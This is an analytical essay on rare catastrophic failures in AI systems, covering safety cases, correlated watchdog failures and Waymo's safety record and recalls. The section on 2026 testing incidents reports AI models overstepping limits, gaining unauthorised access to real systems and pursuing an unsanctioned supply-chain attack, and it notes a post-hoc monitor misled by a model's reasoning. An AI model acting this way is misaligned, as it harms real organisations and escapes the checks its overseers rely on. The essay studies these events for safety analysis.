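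Woodside and Hendrycks list several criticisms of this research without endorsing them all. One is that a warning may come too late, when a rogue system is already unstoppable. This is a more serious problem when the failure is fast and the response is slow. In the Flash Crash, an automatic pause steadied prices before a committee could have met. Another criticism is that detecting a danger does not remove it. A detector might reveal that a model is deceptive without making it honest. The same tools could also help a totalitarian government watch its citizens.

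Some critics expect the problem to go away as models become more intelligent, because such models will detect anomalies easily. Woodside and Hendrycks reply that it is hard to argue that even a superintelligence could detect every black swan as soon as it began to emerge. This is a good reason to keep working on detection, but it also implies that some black swans will not be caught in time. Competent errors are particularly hard to detect, because each step may look normal even though the goal is wrong.

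### Safety cases and shared flaws

If neither training nor detection can rule out black swans, developers need another argument that a system is safe to release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) examines how they could build one. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting, and several British industries already use them. Clymer and colleagues define a black swan as a rare but catastrophic failure and, unlike Taleb, do not require it to be a surprise.

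Clymer and colleagues argue against relying on tests because a system receives many more inputs in use than during evaluation. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in 10 million, a test of a million inputs has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a billion inputs in use would produce about 100. They conclude that black swans are a fundamental barrier to showing that every AI system in a large population will always behave safely.

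They propose fault tolerance instead, which means designing a system to survive the failure of a part. A brake cable may snap so rarely that no test catches it, yet some cable will snap once enough cars are on the road. If each wheel has its own independent brake, the driver can still stop. Similarly, developers could have "watchdog" models check an AI agent's actions, so that a catastrophe would require several models to misbehave together.

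The benefit of using several models depends mostly on whether they fail independently. Three models that each fail on one input in 1,000, independently of one another, will all fail together on one in a billion. But if 1% of each model's failures come from inputs on which all three fail, they will fail together on about one input in 100,000, which is 10,000 times as often.

Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem and list possible shared causes. The watchdogs might make similar mistakes because they learned from similar data, or the agent might find a way to fool them all. Several models might also be waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Developers would have to show that each cause is unlikely. They could release a system in stages to catch a rise in independent failures, but shared failures might come without warning. Clymer and colleagues rate this type of argument as only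 moderately strong, partly because nobody can be sure that the list includes every cause, including those nobody has thought of.

They are more optimistic about an ordinary input that causes every model to fail at once. They mention it only in a footnote and expect developers to rule it out easily by training the models to behave differently from one another. Hendrycks's work on images gives reason to doubt this, since the same photographs caused errors in models of very different designs. Verifying that the models fail independently also brings back the measurement problem. To confirm with 95% confidence that three models fail together less than once in a billion inputs, a tester would need about three billion trials without a joint failure.

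### The testing incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 can help test whether dangerous failures by recent AI agents resemble those Hendrycks described. The people who investigated these incidents were asking different questions, so any comparison with his account is an interpretation.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model hardly changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

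This resembles a competent error in an unfamiliar situation. The models skilfully pursued their assigned exercise against the wrong targets, and Anthropic had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation, because separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before, and was surprised only by how severe the consequences could be.

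Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. That fits a competent error better, because correcting the mistaken assumption changed the model's behaviour.

The incidents also show that a count of nines can be high just because the situations that lead to failure are rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as these four, which involved seven runs. Seven failures in 481 million is a reliability of 7.8 nines. But in a simulated task based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, a reliability of 0.1 nines. Newer models were still willing to do so about 30% of the time.

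Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. In the risk equation, this isolation would have reduced exposure. When Anthropic later tested its new live monitors, they reliably caught the behaviour. A different set of monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor shared the flaw it was supposed to catch, which can also happen with the watchdogs in a safety case.

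A separate incident may fit the framing less well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was also running Mythos 5 without some of the model's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in the test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

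In October 2026, AISI published an examination of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on. AISI called what happened "alignment failures". If that is right, the problem belongs more under alignment than robustness in Hendrycks's division of the field, and training on more unusual situations might not fix it.

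## Self-driving cars as the test case

Driving is the main practical example in the 2021 paper, and it is now the easiest to check because driverless taxis have since covered hundreds of millions of miles. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that long tails "continue to thwart" autonomous vehicles. They called this a decades-long challenge and only a preview of what systems will face in environments more complex than a road.

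Hendrycks and colleagues offered little evidence. They cited Tesla's AI Day, the carmaker's 2021 presentation, for the claim that petabytes of driving data had not been enough. They cited it again, along with a 2019 lecture by Drago Anguelov of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, as a precedent for testing on simulated rare events. Developers are credible about their own difficulties, since they have little reason to exaggerate them. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave no failure rate and did not compare the cars with human drivers in the same scenes.

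### How developers handle rare scenes

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai describes the company's self-driving system. Each car has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures shapes and distances with laser light. Cameras can read signs and detect the colour of a traffic light, while radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a detailed map of the road's permanent features, which leaves more computing power for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. A separate safety layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it.

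Waymo looks for rare scenes with an AI "critic" that searches for bad driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers then study the hardest cases. Other traffic in the simulator reacts to what the car does, unlike traffic in a replayed recording. If the car brakes sooner in a replay than it did on the road, the driver behind carries on as before.

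A fleet of this size drives four million miles a week and encounters one-in-a-million-mile events every week. It would encounter an event that happens once in 10 billion miles only about once in 48 years, so engineers have to think of that event themselves and build it in simulation.

Developers can also avoid relying on the car's own judgement by having remote staff step in when a car has trouble, or by restricting where and when the cars drive. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026), in *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*, that Waymo's service is "highly automated" but not autonomous, because so many people work behind the scenes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting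 a flooded lane. While engineers worked on a lasting repair, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. Better anomaly detection alone would not have helped, because the cars could detect the hazard and still respond badly.

Most of these methods don't simply feed more data to one model, which supports the claim that data is not enough. But scale has also helped. Thirumalai credits part of Waymo's progress to replacing many small, specialised programs with a few large models trained on vast datasets.

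### What mileage can prove

A long record without a fatal crash is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. After 200 million miles without one, the 95% upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes is still about 1.5 per 100 million miles. This comes from the earlier bound of about 3/n for n trials without a failure, with miles as the trials. It assumes that fatal crashes happen independently and at a constant rate.

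US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. A fleet could therefore drive 200 million miles without killing anyone and still be somewhat more dangerous than the average driver. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no more than one-fifth of the national one, it would have to drive 1.25 billion miles without a death.

The calculation also assumes that the same system drove all the miles. Reimer warns that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the record may describe a technology that no longer exists. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and a release dated 20 August introduced a fault that made cars drive past stopped school buses. The fleet drove two million miles a week that autumn, so a release used for two months would cover about 17 million miles. Having no deaths over that distance would rule out only rates above about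 17 deaths per 100 million miles, or 14 times the national rate. Much of the software carries over between releases, so some of the old record still applies, but nobody knows how much, because one altered component can change how the rest behaves.

### Waymo's safety record

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so there is enough mileage to compare their rate with that of human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer causing any injury. The first figure implies about three serious crashes instead of 58. With three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number extends only to about nine, so chance cannot explain the difference.

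The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who do safety research for Waymo. They take Waymo's crashes, regardless of who was at fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, the researchers raise the human injury rate. They make no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes that comparison slightly less favourable to Waymo.

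Insurance claims were also lower for Waymo than for human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reduction in injury crashes has also been fairly stable. It was 80% in an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and is now 82%. This partly answers Reimer's concern, because the average changed little while the software was being updated.

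The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, who cannot be excluded because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's researchers also lack the data to adjust for the time of day. The cities where Waymo operates get little snow, so the results do not show how its cars would perform in a northern winter.

Nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo avoided were collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where its cars had 15 and human drivers would have had 404. Intersections are an ordinary part of driving, and a self-driving car can do much better there by avoiding crashes caused by distraction or drunk driving, without being any better at handling rare, unexpected events. The human figures also exclude freeways, where Waymo had the most trouble in 2026, so the comparison doesn't establish how safe its cars are there.

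### Faults that returned

Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said that the software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all the recalled vehicles by 29 June.

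The problem continued after that. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents listing eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including three outside California.

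On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries, but it had no permanent repair and kept the cars off freeways. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November. The failure resembles the half-hidden stop signs in the 2021 paper, since the car had to keep acting on an instruction it could no longer see.

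The school bus fault also began with a sensible rule, that Waymo's cars should not obstruct buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus then sometimes concluded that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. They moved out of the way competently, but they should have stayed still. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. By 17 November 2025 it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

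More violations followed. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents there on 12 and 14 January. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, noting that most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo completed it (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Later changes may have worked where the recall did not, though police do not catch every violation.

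### Fixing problems as they appear

The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives a general reason why such repairs might disappoint. It imagines a fire insurer that earns $2.5 million a month and whose monthly claims total about $N million once every N^1.5 months. Claims of $5 million come about once a year, and claims of $25 million about once a decade. After each big fire, the company finds a way to prevent that kind of fire. Over several decades the yearly and ten-yearly claims disappear, but the largest ones remain because they have different causes. According to the essay, the expected profit is still minus infinity, as it was at the start. The company also no longer sees the medium-sized fires that might have alarmed it.

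The numbers in the example do not lead to that result. If the smallest monthly total is $1 million and the exponent is 1.5, as in the earlier worked example, claims average $3 million a month. The insurer's average loss is then finite, at $0.5 million a month. Preventing every claim below $25 million would cut average claims to $0.6 million and make the company profitable. An infinite average would need an exponent of 1 or lower. At an exponent of 1.1, claims would average $11 million, and preventing the same claims would only reduce that to about $8 million. The benefit of fixing problems as they appear therefore depends on how heavy the tail is.

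One reader also objected that an insurer can never owe more than the total value of its policies. The essay's author agreed that most harms have a limit, with existential risk as the main exception, but said the usual difficulty is the number of different rare problems. A self-driving car might have 100 subsystems and fail when any six interact in a new way. The essay gives the number of possibilities as 100^6, or a trillion. Counting each group of six different subsystems only once gives about 1.2 billion, still far too many to repair one at a time. Another reader answered that possible failures need not be likely, and that real cars failed in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it.

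Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had applied a similar argument to cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). He warned that if surprises on the road have a heavy-tailed distribution, a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe. The car must also recognise when it has encountered a surprise and stay safe while it cannot determine how to respond.

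Waymo's record supports the argument about numerous rare problems. Its cars entered construction zones by driving past ramp signs in April and between cones in May, and fixing one of these failures would not necessarily prevent the other. The school bus fault came from an interaction between two parts of the software, each reasonable on its own. Because only two parts were involved, engineers might have found the fault with more thorough testing.

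The record fits the insurance example less well. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger for serious crashes (95%) than for injury crashes in general (82%). It should be smallest in the worst crashes if repairs had removed the frequent, minor failures and left the disastrous ones. The faults that came back were also fairly frequent and mostly harmless. So far, the cars have had more trouble with a long tail of inputs than with a heavy tail of harms, but three serious crashes are too few to draw conclusions about accidents that might happen once in a billion miles.

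Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that rare scenes would remain difficult, but "thwart" was too strong a word. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets, with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. Its troubles are also weak evidence about black swans, because engineers know that roads flood and that police direct traffic, and Waymo had written special rules for buses. The software handled these known unknowns badly. Before freeway rides resume in California, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. The last category is harder to test than the first two because nobody can list every hazard in it.

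### One fault in thousands of cars

A crash caused by a single self-driving car can be terrible for the people involved, but the harm is limited and does not spread. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

Cars that share software do not fail independently. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the school bus recall had the fault, which had reached them through a single software release. On 18 May, seven cars in the same region drove into construction lanes.

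So far, shared faults have caused scattered incidents, because each car had to meet a school bus or a closed lane before anything went wrong. A fault triggered in every car at once could be much worse. If an update made every car misread traffic lights from a certain date, the crashes would all begin within minutes, and their number would depend on how many cars were on the road. The discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails?* includes the example of a faulty software deployment that ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in about 45 minutes in 2012. That fault was confined to one company, but it shows how little time there may be to react.

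Mileage is almost no help in estimating this risk. Cars with the same software share its faults, so a million miles of driving are not a million independent trials. Years or software releases would be better units, but there are few of either. Five years without a fleet-wide accident would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.6 such accidents a year.

Releasing software gradually can expose a fault before it reaches every car, but only if a situation that triggers the fault comes up in time. The release with the school bus fault was in wide use by mid-September 2025, before the first known incident on 22 September. A company can also repair a whole fleet as quickly as a faulty update can spread. Waymo's first school bus update took 12 days to reach every affected car, and the company could withdraw all its driverless cars from freeways without waiting for a repair. The ability to withdraw cars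 makes driving a relatively forgiving test case, because a robotaxi company can stop its service and lose little more than money, while a hospital or power grid that depended on a faulty system might have no safe way to switch it off.
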